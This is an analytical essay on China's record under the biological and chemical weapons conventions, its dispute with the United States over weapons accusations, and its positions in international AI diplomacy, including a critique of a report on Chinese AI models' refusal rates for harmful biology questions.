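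Russia has been more obstructive than China. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how Russian objections reduced the annual meeting of BWC members in December 2025 to a formality. None of the dozen or so delegations that spoke gave Russia explicit support, so China did not openly defend it there. There is also no public sign that China pressed Russia to give way, although their foreign ministers had issued a joint statement on strengthening the BWC in 2021.

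The working group's chair, a Brazilian ambassador, opened the August 2026 session by citing reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but no part is final until they accept the whole text. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference has warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement.

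### Trump's proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI verification system that "everyone can trust". This was unexpected because the United States had opposed a binding protocol for more than two decades. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes the speech as a political opening for members who want to strengthen the convention.

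China avoided responding directly to the American plan. The next day, a reporter asked the foreign ministry what it thought of the speech in general, and spokesperson Guo Jiakun talked about the authority of the United Nations without mentioning biological weapons (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 24, 2025*, 2025). China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, came closest to a response in October, when he said that China "welcomes concrete proposals from all sides" on a verification mechanism but didn't name the American plan (Shen, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, 2025). The white paper that followed in November repeated the demand for a binding protocol and did not mention using AI to verify it.

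The American plan gave China little to accept or refuse. The Trench's analysis of the speech, *A very thin gruel indeed*, notes that Trump often departed from the prepared text, so the relevant agencies may not have backed some of his policy remarks. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, attended an American event on the plan in Geneva that December, but many details were still unsettled.

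The idea also has technical problems. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) asks whether governments would trust a shared system if nobody could see how it reached its conclusions. A system trained on classified information might also leak some of it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could still help members collect and compare the information they already exchange. But AI can't replace a verification regime, and members haven't agreed to one.

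In August 2026, eleven months after the speech, American diplomats in Geneva were still questioning the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Shen's reply did not commit China to anything, but it was reasonable because the United States had not yet offered a system for China to examine. A government eager for inspections might have asked the Americans to give the working group a detailed plan.

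### The Tianjin Guidelines

China has had more success with a voluntary code for scientists. It proposed one at the BWC's 2016 review conference and discussed a draft with foreign experts in Tianjin in June 2018. Chinese scientists and their foreign partners agreed on the final version, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, in July 2021, and the InterAcademy Partnership endorsed it.

The ten principles cover:

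- ethical standards
- laws and norms
- responsible conduct of research
- respect for research participants
- management of the research process
- education and training
- publication of results
- public engagement
- the role of institutions
- international cooperation

Nobody has to adopt the guidelines, and Shen asked other countries only to draw on them "voluntarily".

The guidelines have had some influence on other codes. The World Health Organization included them in its guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences, and China circulated them as a document of the UN General Assembly. No known published study shows that they have changed what laboratories do. China's Biosecurity Law already gives laboratories stricter duties than the guidelines could.

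Countries disputed even this mild text at the August 2026 session. The United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned the guidelines from the working group's draft report, and Iran wanted members only to "take note" of them. China pointed out that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and said it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

Ten years of diplomatic work on the code suggest that some Chinese officials care about scientists misusing biology. The code also brings Beijing prestige, because it is named after a Chinese city, and it requires almost nothing of the government.

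### Inspections of the chemical industry

The CWC requires much more of China than the BWC does. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had carried out 701 inspections in China, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. That is about 25 inspections a year since the treaty took effect in 1997. The government says in the white paper that China has more declared industrial facilities, and has received more inspections, than any other member. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the total at 710 inspections by March 2025.

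These visits burden companies, which must keep records, open their plants to foreign inspectors and explain what they make. China doesn't accept such outside checks on its AI companies or biological laboratories. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, China also declared that it had former chemical weapons production facilities, an embarrassing fact it could have tried to hide.

The large number of inspections mainly reflects the size of China's chemical industry. Routine OPCW inspections cover only sites that a government has declared, so even 701 clean visits would provide little evidence about whether China had a secret site. China also had economic reasons to join, since the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

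China wants to change how the OPCW chooses plants to inspect. It submitted a position paper in 2023 calling for a "more reasonable and more efficient" system, and Shen has asked for a more "balanced" one. China may want this partly to shift some of the burden to other countries. That is a fair request from the most inspected member, as long as how often a plant is inspected still depends on its risk.

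### Who may assign blame

China is less willing to support inspectors when they have to identify an attacker. It voted with the rest of the UN Security Council in 2013 to make Syria give up its chemical weapons, and in 2015 to create a joint UN and OPCW team that would identify those responsible for attacks there. After the team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, China joined Russia in vetoing sanctions in February 2017.

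In 2018 China voted against letting the OPCW identify who carried out chemical attacks, but members approved the change by 82 to 24. In 2021 China voted against suspending some of Syria's rights as a member, but the suspension passed by 87 to 15.

In October 2025, Shen repeated China's argument that attribution beyond the convention's mandate divides the members and should be avoided. This argument has some merit, since the OPCW had usually worked by consensus and the votes on Syria split its members. But if inspectors could confirm a sarin attack and weren't allowed to say who carried it out, future attackers would have less to fear.

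China has been more cooperative when the government being investigated agrees to it. Shen supported the OPCW's work with Syria's transitional authorities to investigate the remaining chemical stocks and finish destroying them.

The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. China has nominated experts and laboratories for the UN's list, and in 2022 and 2024 it led exercises that tested how well laboratories could do this work (闫, 2026, *中俄等18国发表联合声明*).

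In October 2026 China, Russia and 16 other countries, including Iran and Belarus, called for a review of the rules for these investigations. The UN approved the rules in 1990 and has changed them only once since then, when it updated some technical appendices in 2007. An update makes sense because science has advanced, but a review could also let governments that dislike independent investigators try to restrict them.

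The 18 countries promised to hold anyone who uses such weapons responsible. China's votes on Syria give reason to doubt its commitment to that promise. Its position in the review will be better evidence of what it wants, especially its position on whether investigators may start work without the Security Council's permission.

### Japan's abandoned weapons and Unit 731

China also joined these treaties as a past victim of both kinds of weapon. In the white paper, the government counts 1,791 documented uses of chemical weapons by Japanese forces during their invasion of China, with more than 200,000 casualties. The retreating army buried or dumped many of its remaining shells and drums, which by China's count have poisoned more than 2,000 people since 1945. In August 2003, construction workers in Qiqihar dug up drums of mustard agent, which killed one person and injured more than 40.

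The CWC requires Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China and to provide the experts and equipment. In the 1990s Japan estimated that about 700,000 munitions remained in China, while Chinese estimates were as high as about 2 million. The largest known burial site is at Haerbaling, in the north-eastern province of Jilin. Japan missed the original deadline of 2007 and later ones in 2012, 2016 and 2022. The current plan runs to 2027.

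China blames Japan's delay in destroying its abandoned chemical weapons on a lack of effort. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, the Chinese delegation said that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% in a year while its defence budget rose. More than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended the delegation's event, according to the Xinhua report *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). China also accuses Japan of not fully disclosing where its army left the weapons. Some of the delay is technical, though, and the Chinese government itself mentions the difficulty of finding weapons under water and deep in the ground.

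Two months earlier, China had taken the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, and diplomats from 12 countries to see the sites in Jilin. The visit coincided with China's annual commemoration of victory over Japan. China Daily's *Japan urged to thoroughly destroy its chemical weapons abandoned in China* (2026) reported the foreign ministry's account that the visitors urged Japan to finish destroying the weapons "without further delay". Dallafior was milder in November, calling the destruction "a difficult task, but one that must be accomplished".

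China's complaint is legally sound, and the danger to people near the sites is real. The complaint also puts pressure on Japan, with no downside for Beijing. It shows that the government takes chemical weapons seriously when its own citizens are the victims, but it is weak evidence of how the government would handle a risk from its own companies or army.

Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological weapons unit near Harbin, experimented on prisoners and killed at least 3,000 of them. Japanese forces also spread plague and other diseases in Chinese towns, and historians still dispute how many people died. After the war, the United States protected the unit's leaders from prosecution in exchange for their data. Chinese diplomats bring up this history when they criticise Japan or the United States.

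Chinese officials probably find biological weapons more repugnant because they were used against China, and being caught making them would embarrass Beijing. But countries that have suffered such attacks sometimes build the weapons themselves in the name of deterrence, so we can't infer from this history what China does now.

### What the 2025 white paper says about AI

The government published the white paper on 27 November 2025, two decades after its previous one on arms control. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* points to a new chapter on "leading international security governance in emerging fields", including outer space, cyberspace and AI. On this reading, Beijing now wants to help write the rules for new technologies as well as defend its record on old weapons.

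In the section on chemical weapons, the government includes AI in a list of problems facing the CWC, describing security concerns about the "convergence" of AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, thought this was the first time the central government had directly highlighted the risk in a policy document. The State Council speaks for the whole government, so its statement has more authority than TC260's frameworks.

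But it is only part of one sentence, and the government doesn't explain how AI might help someone make a chemical weapon or what companies should do about it. Concordia AI also noticed that the sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters don't mention risks from AI. The biosecurity section warns that people may misuse "new biotechnologies" but gives no further detail.

The omission is odd because TC260 had described terrorists using AI to make biological weapons only two months earlier. The foreign ministry coordinates China's work on the BWC and has an arms control department that handles AI, so its diplomats were well placed to connect the two. Because other Chinese bodies have written about AI and biology, Concordia AI suggests that the government may have mentioned chemicals mainly to publicise a workshop it had just hosted with the OPCW. That is plausible, as the same section lists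 the workshop among China's achievements.

In the chapter on military AI, the government says more broadly that it takes "necessary measures to mitigate proliferation risks" and wants people to keep control of weapons systems. The passage doesn't specify the measures and is about armies, so it wouldn't commit China to testing a commercial chatbot.

Alongside these warnings, China consistently stresses in the white paper that security controls shouldn't stop developing countries from using new technology, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. China could use the same argument against strict international limits on AI models for chemistry or biology.

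### The workshops with the OPCW

China and the OPCW held a workshop on AI and chemical safety in Shanghai from 17 to 20 June 2025. It was the organisation's first AI training programme for member states, and 39 people from 28 countries attended. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes 13 presentations, a discussion and visits to a chemical industry park and a university.

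Much of the programme covered the benefits of AI, such as faster drug discovery and robots that inspect dangerous facilities. Participants also saw an online tool that works out ways to make known and unknown compounds. Terrorism was also a theme. According to the OPCW, AI tools for drug discovery "could also be used to create toxic chemicals" or to help design biological toxins. Chinese officials co-hosted the meeting, although China's leaders avoid naming this kind of misuse.

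The results were modest. Participants wanted the OPCW to consider using AI in its work and called for guidelines in line with the convention. The OPCW promised more training, including a yearly event. China presented its AI regulation as a case study but did not take on any new obligation to test models or restrict chemical tools.

A few days later, the OPCW's expert group on AI met in Shanghai, at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, according to the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). Another four-day workshop took place in Hangzhou in September 2026. The Hangzhou government's *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that the vice minister of industry, Xie Yuansheng, offered to help create AI "public goods" for the ban on chemical weapons and to help poorer countries catch up.

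Such offers win China goodwill among developing countries, but the host ministry, MIIT, could do more at home. MIIT promotes AI, regulates controlled chemicals and runs China's national office for the CWC, and its think tank, CAICT, tests AI models. Few other governments have put so many of the relevant powers in one ministry. MIIT isn't known to have asked CAICT to measure whether Chinese models help people make chemical weapons, though it could do so without waiting for a new treaty or a general AI law.

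### Is it safe to support what others will block?

Sceptics can argue that China risks little by supporting BWC inspections. The United States has opposed a binding protocol since 2001, and under the consensus rule one objection is enough to block it, so China is unlikely to face inspections.

Suppose a government secretly fears inspections. It would lose 100 units if they happened, but it gains 5 units of goodwill by supporting a protocol that would require them. If it thinks the protocol has a 2% chance of being adopted, its expected loss is 2 units, so it still benefits from supporting the protocol. At 10%, the expected loss is 10 units, and the government would do better to find objections. With these numbers, support is weak evidence of sincerity unless the government thinks the chance is above 5%.

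The chance that China would accept biological inspectors may have risen a little after Trump's speech. Two months later, China repeated its call for a binding protocol. Its long experience with chemical inspectors also makes its acceptance of biological ones more believable. A government with something to hide would be taking a risk by making that call, because a future American president might agree to negotiate, and Beijing would then have to explain why it had changed its mind.

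But China has never had to settle the difficult details in a finished treaty, such as who could demand a visit, how quickly inspectors could arrive and whether they could enter military laboratories. Expected visits to declared plants are much easier to accept than a surprise search after an accusation. China's votes on Syria also suggest that it would want a BWC system in which inspectors collect facts and governments decide what they mean. China could sincerely support verification with these limits and still oppose the kind most likely to catch a violator.

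China could do more to show its commitment to the BWC without American consent. It could publish its yearly BWC reports in full, or publicly press Russia to let the annual meetings go ahead. It could also invite foreign experts into a military biodefence laboratory, as Germany did in Munich in 2016. China isn't known to have hosted such a visit. One visit couldn't prove that every other laboratory complied with the treaty, but it would require Beijing to give up some secrecy, which its speeches in favour of a protocol have never required.

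## What military texts and mutual accusations show

The United States suspects Chinese military scientists of research that the Biological Weapons Convention may forbid, but in its latest public findings it doesn't accuse China of currently running a biological weapons programme. China makes similar charges about American laboratories. Outsiders can't settle either set of charges from public evidence. The dispute helps explain why two governments that both say they fear biological attack tell each other so little about it.

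### Chinese officers on biology and war

Foreign writers who worry about the PLA's interest in biology often quote the same three Chinese authors or works. Defense One's *Weaponizing Biotech* (2019) and The Washington Times (2020) give the key phrases in English. Wortzel's *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology and Cognitive Enhancement* (2022) translates the title of one of the books.

| Author and post | Work | Wording in English | Standing |
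|---|---|---|---|
| He Fuchu, then president of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences | Published argument, 2015 | Biotechnology will become the new "strategic commanding heights" of national defence | A serving general's opinion |
| Zhang Shibo, a retired general and former president of the PLA's National Defense University | *The New High Ground for War* (战争新高地), 2017 | Biotechnology shows "strong signs characteristic of an offensive capability", which might include "specific ethnic genetic attacks" | A retired general's opinion |
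| National Defense University, with Xiao Tianliang as editor | *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), 2017 edition | New kinds of biological warfare could include "specific ethnic genetic attacks" | Textbook |

The textbook carries the most weight because officers study it. Defense One describes it as relatively authoritative and notes that the 2017 edition was the first with a section on biology. But it isn't doctrine in the sense of rules for how commanders should fight. The PLA keeps those rules secret, including the outline for joint operations it adopted in 2020. The Academy of Military Sciences also publishes *Science of Military Strategy*, which many specialists consider closer to official thinking.

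The Washington Times ignored the difference when it wrote that "theory was made into doctrine" in the university's textbook, and concluded that China was "evidently eager to violate" the BWC. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Biotech Frontier* also presents these texts as alarming but warns against reading them as official doctrine. It describes as more striking the fact that scholars and scientists at several influential institutions repeat the same themes.

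The most notorious phrase is 特定种族基因攻击. Its word-for-word translation is "specific ethnic genetic attacks", but "genetic attacks on specific races" would be more natural English. The word 种族 usually means race, while Chinese officials normally call the country's own ethnic groups 民族. The phrase has no subject, so it names a type of attack without indicating whether China would carry it out or suffer it. In PLA usage, "military struggle", the term the textbook applies to biology, covers deterrence and peacetime preparation as well as fighting.

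These passages could be warnings about what an enemy might do. The Jamestown Foundation doubts that they are only warnings, because the writers seem to have considered the advantages of such weapons despite their fear of foreign programmes and the memory of Japan's germ attacks. In 2000 the Project for the New American Century, a Washington think tank, also speculated that biological weapons aimed at particular genotypes might become "a politically useful tool", but few people would take that as proof of an American weapons programme.

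Much of the PLA's interest in biology is unrelated to germs. He Fuchu's list ran from new materials to "brain control" weapons, and armies also want better treatment for the wounded. The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, says that "prominent PLA thinkers believe that biotechnology is poised to transform warfare". The remark appears in a passage on industrial policy that also covers new medicines, genomics and brain research. The Chinese texts are therefore good evidence that senior officers expect biology to matter in war, but weak evidence that anyone has ordered a weapon.

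### Concern and violation in the American findings

The State Department publishes a yearly report on how other countries keep their arms control promises. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), it needs the agreement of the intelligence agencies and consults the defence and energy departments. The latest known edition, by the U.S. State Department (2025), came out in April 2025 and covers 2024. It uses different language for each of the four countries it discusses under the BWC:

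| Country | Article I (the ban) | Article II (destruction of old weapons) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation, with an offensive programme today | Violation |
| North Korea | Violation, with an offensive programme today | Violation |
| Iran | Concern, and a belief that Iran still intends to do offensive research | No finding |
| China | Concern about activities with possible weapons uses, including military research on toxins | Not enough information to judge |

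The department defines a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to obtain or keep agents for use as weapons. It says that Russia and North Korea have such programmes now, but it applies the term to China only for the period from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s.

China joined the BWC in 1984, so an offensive programme that lasted until the late 1980s would have broken the treaty for several years. That is a more serious charge about the past than the formal finding. However, the department carelessly writes that China produced weapons at two sites before "signing the BWC in 1972", although on the same page it correctly dates China's membership to 1984.

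Small changes in the wording of the findings have attracted a lot of attention. The Washington Times (2021) noted that the 2021 edition no longer called the military uses of China's research "potential", and took this as a sign of new intelligence. The missing word is weak evidence of that, since dual-use research has potential military uses by definition. The word was back by 2025, in the phrase "potential BW applications". The 2025 edition also says that China "previously engaged" in the worrying activities, but then describes military medical institutions doing such work in 2024.

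In a brief mention of AI, the department judges that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons, but it doesn't claim that China has done so. The same judgement about capability would be true of almost any country with trained biologists and internet access.

American officials have also said that they lack assurance that China is complying with the chemical weapons treaty, without alleging a breach. In its 2021 report, the Pentagon said that the United States "cannot certify" that China had met its obligations, because of research on toxins and "pharmaceutical-based agents", according to NDTV. These agents are chemicals related to medicines that a military might want in order to incapacitate people. Bonnie Jenkins, a State Department under secretary, raised the same "compliance concerns" at the OPCW's annual conference in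 November 2024, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which He Fuchu once led, and to research institutes under it. The department's stated reasons included supposed brain-control weapons but not germ weapons.

### What the public can check

The State Department published no documents with its findings on China and said more information might be available at a higher classification level. Its public case is that military medical institutions study toxins, that China's yearly BWC reports omit some of that research, and that those reports have never mentioned an offensive programme or the two old production sites.

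The toxin research is the weakest of these grounds for suspicion, because the BWC allows research for protection and an army must study toxins to develop antidotes. The Washington Times (2024) cited a 2014 paper, funded by a Chinese government science foundation, on the military potential of toxins. But the scientists published it in an international journal, which would be unlikely if the work were part of a secret programme. The omissions from the yearly reports are harder to explain innocently, since China chose what to include, but they still fall well short of showing that it is making weapons.

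China rejects the whole account. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the 2024 findings false and part of an American effort to invent threats as a pretext for containing other countries. He said that such "false narratives" endanger the system built around the BWC. In the remarks The Washington Times quoted, he didn't address the toxin research or the old sites. China could weaken the American case considerably by publishing a history of those two sites, even an embarrassing one. Britain and the United States have acknowledged offensive programmes that they ended before the treaty took effect.

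### Fort Detrick and the laboratories in Ukraine

Chinese officials direct their own suspicions mainly at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland. The United States ran its biological weapons programme from there until President Nixon ended it in 1969, and the base now houses the army's main biodefence laboratory. It has particular meaning in China because its scientists collected data from Japan's Unit 731 after the Second World War. China also accused the United States of germ warfare in Korea in 1952. Most Western historians doubt that charge, partly because of Soviet documents describing faked evidence.

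The modern accusations began with COVID-19. In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. Chinese diplomats later pointed out that American health officials had halted some work at Fort Detrick in 2019 over safety failures, but nobody has produced evidence connecting the halt to the pandemic. In August 2021 China's ambassador in Geneva said that if the World Health Organization (WHO) kept considering a laboratory leak in Wuhan, it should also investigate Fort Detrick and a university laboratory in North Carolina.

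After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it claimed that American-funded laboratories there were developing biological weapons. Zhao demanded an explanation and said that the United States controlled 336 laboratories in 30 countries, including 26 in Ukraine. The Pentagon had paid to improve laboratories in Ukraine, under a programme that began by securing dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. But Ukraine's health and veterinary services ran the laboratories, and the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in the country.

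That November, Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate its claims under the BWC. China was the only other member to vote in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. China's vote was consistent with its support for BWC verification, but the commission would not have investigated China itself.

It's hard to tell how many Chinese officials believe these charges. The charges are useful to Beijing even if nobody believes them, because they answer American accusations and please Russia. They may also be partly sincere, since the United States gave Unit 731's scientists immunity in exchange for their data. Suspicious officials can also point to the American biodefence effort, which is the world's largest, and to the American rejection of the inspection protocol in 2001.

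### The fear of genetic weapons

In October 2023 the Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that some countries had "armed" themselves with weapons that target human genes and could kill people of a chosen race. It also said that some nations were targeting the Chinese population for "ulterior motives". Bela's *China's top spy agency warns of 'gene weapons'* reported that the ministry gave no details and that no Chinese state body had publicly mentioned such a threat before.

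The post partly supports a defensive reading of the 2017 textbook, since the ministry describes the same kind of weapon as something foreigners would use against Chinese people. The post is also consistent with the Biosecurity Law, which sets heavy fines for foreign organisations that collect Chinese genetic material. However, the ministry has a reason to exaggerate because it benefits from public vigilance, and the law protects a valuable industry as well as public safety.

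Some scientists dismiss such weapons as science fiction, while others told Bela that progress in genetics and AI might make them possible. One serious obstacle is that most human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them, so a weapon aimed at one group would miss many of its members and harm many outsiders.

Americans have a similar fear. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data to China. Both governments can defend such limits as protections against espionage and violations of privacy. But the limits also slow joint medical research, and each government can cite the other's limits as evidence of bad intentions.

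### How the COVID-19 dispute changed attitudes to inquiry

Beijing let foreign scientists into Wuhan in early 2021 for a joint study with the WHO, but it resisted inquiries it couldn't help shape. When Australia called for an independent investigation in April 2020, China responded within weeks with trade restrictions, including heavy tariffs on barley. The joint study judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said this possibility needed more investigation and that the visiting team had struggled to get raw data. In July 2021 the WHO proposed a further phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a vice minister of health, refused and called the plan arrogant towards science.

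The two governments' positions on the origin of the pandemic have since moved further apart. In April 2025 the White House put up a web page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin. Later that month China published a white paper arguing that the virus might have appeared in the United States first. In June the WHO's expert group on the subject reported that China still hadn't provided genetic sequences from many early patients, or details of safety conditions at the Wuhan laboratories.

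China's refusals are better evidence of its priorities than of the virus's origin. The information it withheld could have helped prevent another pandemic, but Beijing decided that releasing it would do more political harm than good. The refusals can't show where the virus came from, because a government hiding a laboratory accident would refuse an audit, but so might one that expected the auditors to find embarrassing lapses or believed its accusers had already reached a verdict.

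The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is also weaker evidence about weapons than both sides suggest. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, but they judged in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, so any leak would have been an accident.

### The CNAS case on Chinese AI and biological weapons

American suspicion of Chinese laboratories has begun to extend to Chinese AI models. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that leading Chinese models raise concerns about biological weapons. Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI policy, concedes that the most rigorous studies of the subject left out Chinese models and that the risk of misuse "remains unclear".

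His best evidence is that newer versions of some Chinese models refused far less often than older ones on one set of harmful biology questions. Refusal rates fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models, and from 34% to less than 1% for MiniMax's models. The companies evidently had not checked that this basic protection still worked when they moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

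Refusal rates recovered after public benchmarks showed that they had collapsed, and Remler infers that the companies were fixing their scores rather than building in safety. That may be right, but it also means that Chinese developers respond to publicity. Remler notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most such questions, which contradicts his conclusion that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks. He also writes that Chinese regulations nominally require guardrails against these risks, but the documents that name biological weapons are mostly voluntary. DeepSeek has since paid for an outside assessment that covered biology and published a risk policy, so his account of the companies is partly out of date.

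Remler cites a virology test on which DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on text questions, while human experts averaged 22.6%. He concludes that the model can troubleshoot laboratory work better than trained virologists. The test measured the model's written answers, not how much it would help someone do the work. But R1 dates from January 2025, and newer Chinese models probably know more.

The argument is weakest on the Chinese state. Remler admits that a model as good as R1 may not matter to a government with plenty of skilled scientists. He then relies on China's record, and overstates it. He describes the State Department's concern about dual-use research as being about activities "violating Article I", although the department uses the word "violation" only for Russia and North Korea. He also reports that the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA now consider a laboratory incident the most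 likely origin of COVID-19, but omits that the CIA and the Energy Department hold this view with low confidence and that other agencies have leaned towards a natural origin.

Remler's report therefore supports a narrower claim than it makes. Several Chinese companies released capable models with poor safeguards, which is a reason to worry about terrorists using them but adds almost nothing to the evidence on whether the PLA wants biological weapons. His proposal for quick public assessments of new Chinese models would help fill the gaps he identifies. He also wants a classified testing programme, which might teach the US government a lot but couldn't persuade Chinese officials. One CAC official has already complained of fabricated foreign test reports.

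### Why suspicion makes both sides more secretive

A government that fears biological attack expands its defensive research and hides the details so that an enemy can't learn its weaknesses. This research can look like weapons work from outside, so a rival that sees the secret programme growing expands and hides its own. This can happen even if neither government wants biological weapons. Each new high-security laboratory also adds some risk of an accident.

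Accusations also make it harder to interpret a country's refusal to allow a visit. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret weapons programme. Suppose also that a guilty country would refuse a visit 95% of the time, and an innocent one would refuse half the time to protect its privacy. A refusal then raises the observer's estimate to about 17%. After years of hostile claims, an innocent country might expect visitors to twist whatever they found, and refuse 90% of the time. A refusal should then raise the estimate only to about 10.5%. An observer who doesn't take this into account will become more alarmed with each refusal, make more accusations and get more refusals.

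Chinese officials missed a planned meeting on American concerns related to the Biological Weapons Convention, citing technical problems. According to The Washington Times (2022), this was their first refusal in four years, and they refused again the following year. The timing suggests that the COVID-19 dispute played a part, though China didn't give that as its reason. In April 2024, according to the Department of War, China also suspended its regular talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation. Nuclear weapons and Taiwan were bigger issues in that decision than biology.

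Experts outside government have found it easier to agree. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has close ties to the Chinese government, have held unofficial talks on biosecurity. NTI and CACDA (2026) reported "significant agreement on the nature of the biosecurity risks" facing both countries. They called for joint efforts to assess new risks, including those from the use of AI in the life sciences, and to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from misusing biology. The participants can't commit either government to anything, but they chose a subject on which the two governments could work together without opening military laboratories to inspection or withdrawing their accusations.

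## What China accepts and refuses in AI diplomacy

China readily signs broad international statements about AI risk, including one in 2023 that warned of catastrophic harm. It did not join two later texts that linked AI to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Its talks with the United States have produced a dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the United States, an understanding about human control of military decisions. American officials said in May 2026 that the talks would cover terrorists and other non-state actors, but neither government is known to have published an agenda that names biological or chemical weapons.

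### What China signed, declined and proposed

| Text | China's part | What it contains on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Proposed it | Human control of AI; joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
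| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Attended but did not sign | Severe risk from models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Attended but did not endorse | The need to stop AI from helping states or terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | General language on safe and trustworthy AI |
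| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Proposed it | Risk testing, shared information on threats and emergency response, without naming weapons |
| Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Little; the main subjects are access to AI and economic benefits |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed it in July 2025 and ratified the founding agreement in November 2026 | Coordinated governance and wider access to AI; no known power to test or block a model |

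Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, over the objections of some British politicians. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the summit's declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China wasn't part of that group, but the hosts had arranged the session for like-minded countries, so it's hard to call China's absence a refusal.

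At the Seoul AI summit, ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, such as when it could help someone with chemical or biological weapons. China sent a delegation but didn't join the 27 countries and the European Union that signed the statement, and it gave no known public reason. The sentence on weapons probably wasn't the obstacle, because the Chinese standards committee TC260 described the same danger in its own framework four months later. Beijing may have objected to being left out of the leaders' session the day before, or to the signatories' wish for their AI safety institutes to work together when China had no such institute.

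The Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu, went further than its government when it and 15 other developers promised in Seoul to publish policies on severe risks. In December 2025, METR still knew of no Chinese company with such a policy.

China's signatures in Paris and Delhi are weak evidence of concern. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, so China looked cooperative by signing a text that committed it to nothing. In Delhi, all three countries signed a voluntary declaration.

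In its own proposals, China asks for both AI safety and access to the technology. Xi announced the 2023 initiative at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's scheme for building infrastructure abroad. It addressed misuse by terrorists, but it also opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to cut other countries off from AI. The 2025 plan kept both aims. Chinese diplomats can therefore cite either text against terrorism or against American export controls, and they do the second far more often.

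The new organisation is meant to be based in Shanghai, which would give China more influence than it has at summits run by others. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at the July conference where Xi spoke. These countries have good reason to want cheap models and training, but few could test a frontier model for dangerous biological capabilities themselves, so they would rely on assurances from China or a foreign laboratory.

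### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Xi and President Biden agreed to the idea in California the previous November. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a Chinese delegation that included the science ministry, the planning commission, the CAC and MIIT.

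The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden were more specific in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It required little of either country, because neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles and neither offered a way to verify compliance. The statement covers states' own arsenals, so it has no direct bearing on terrorists and does not address commercial AI systems that escape their developers' control.

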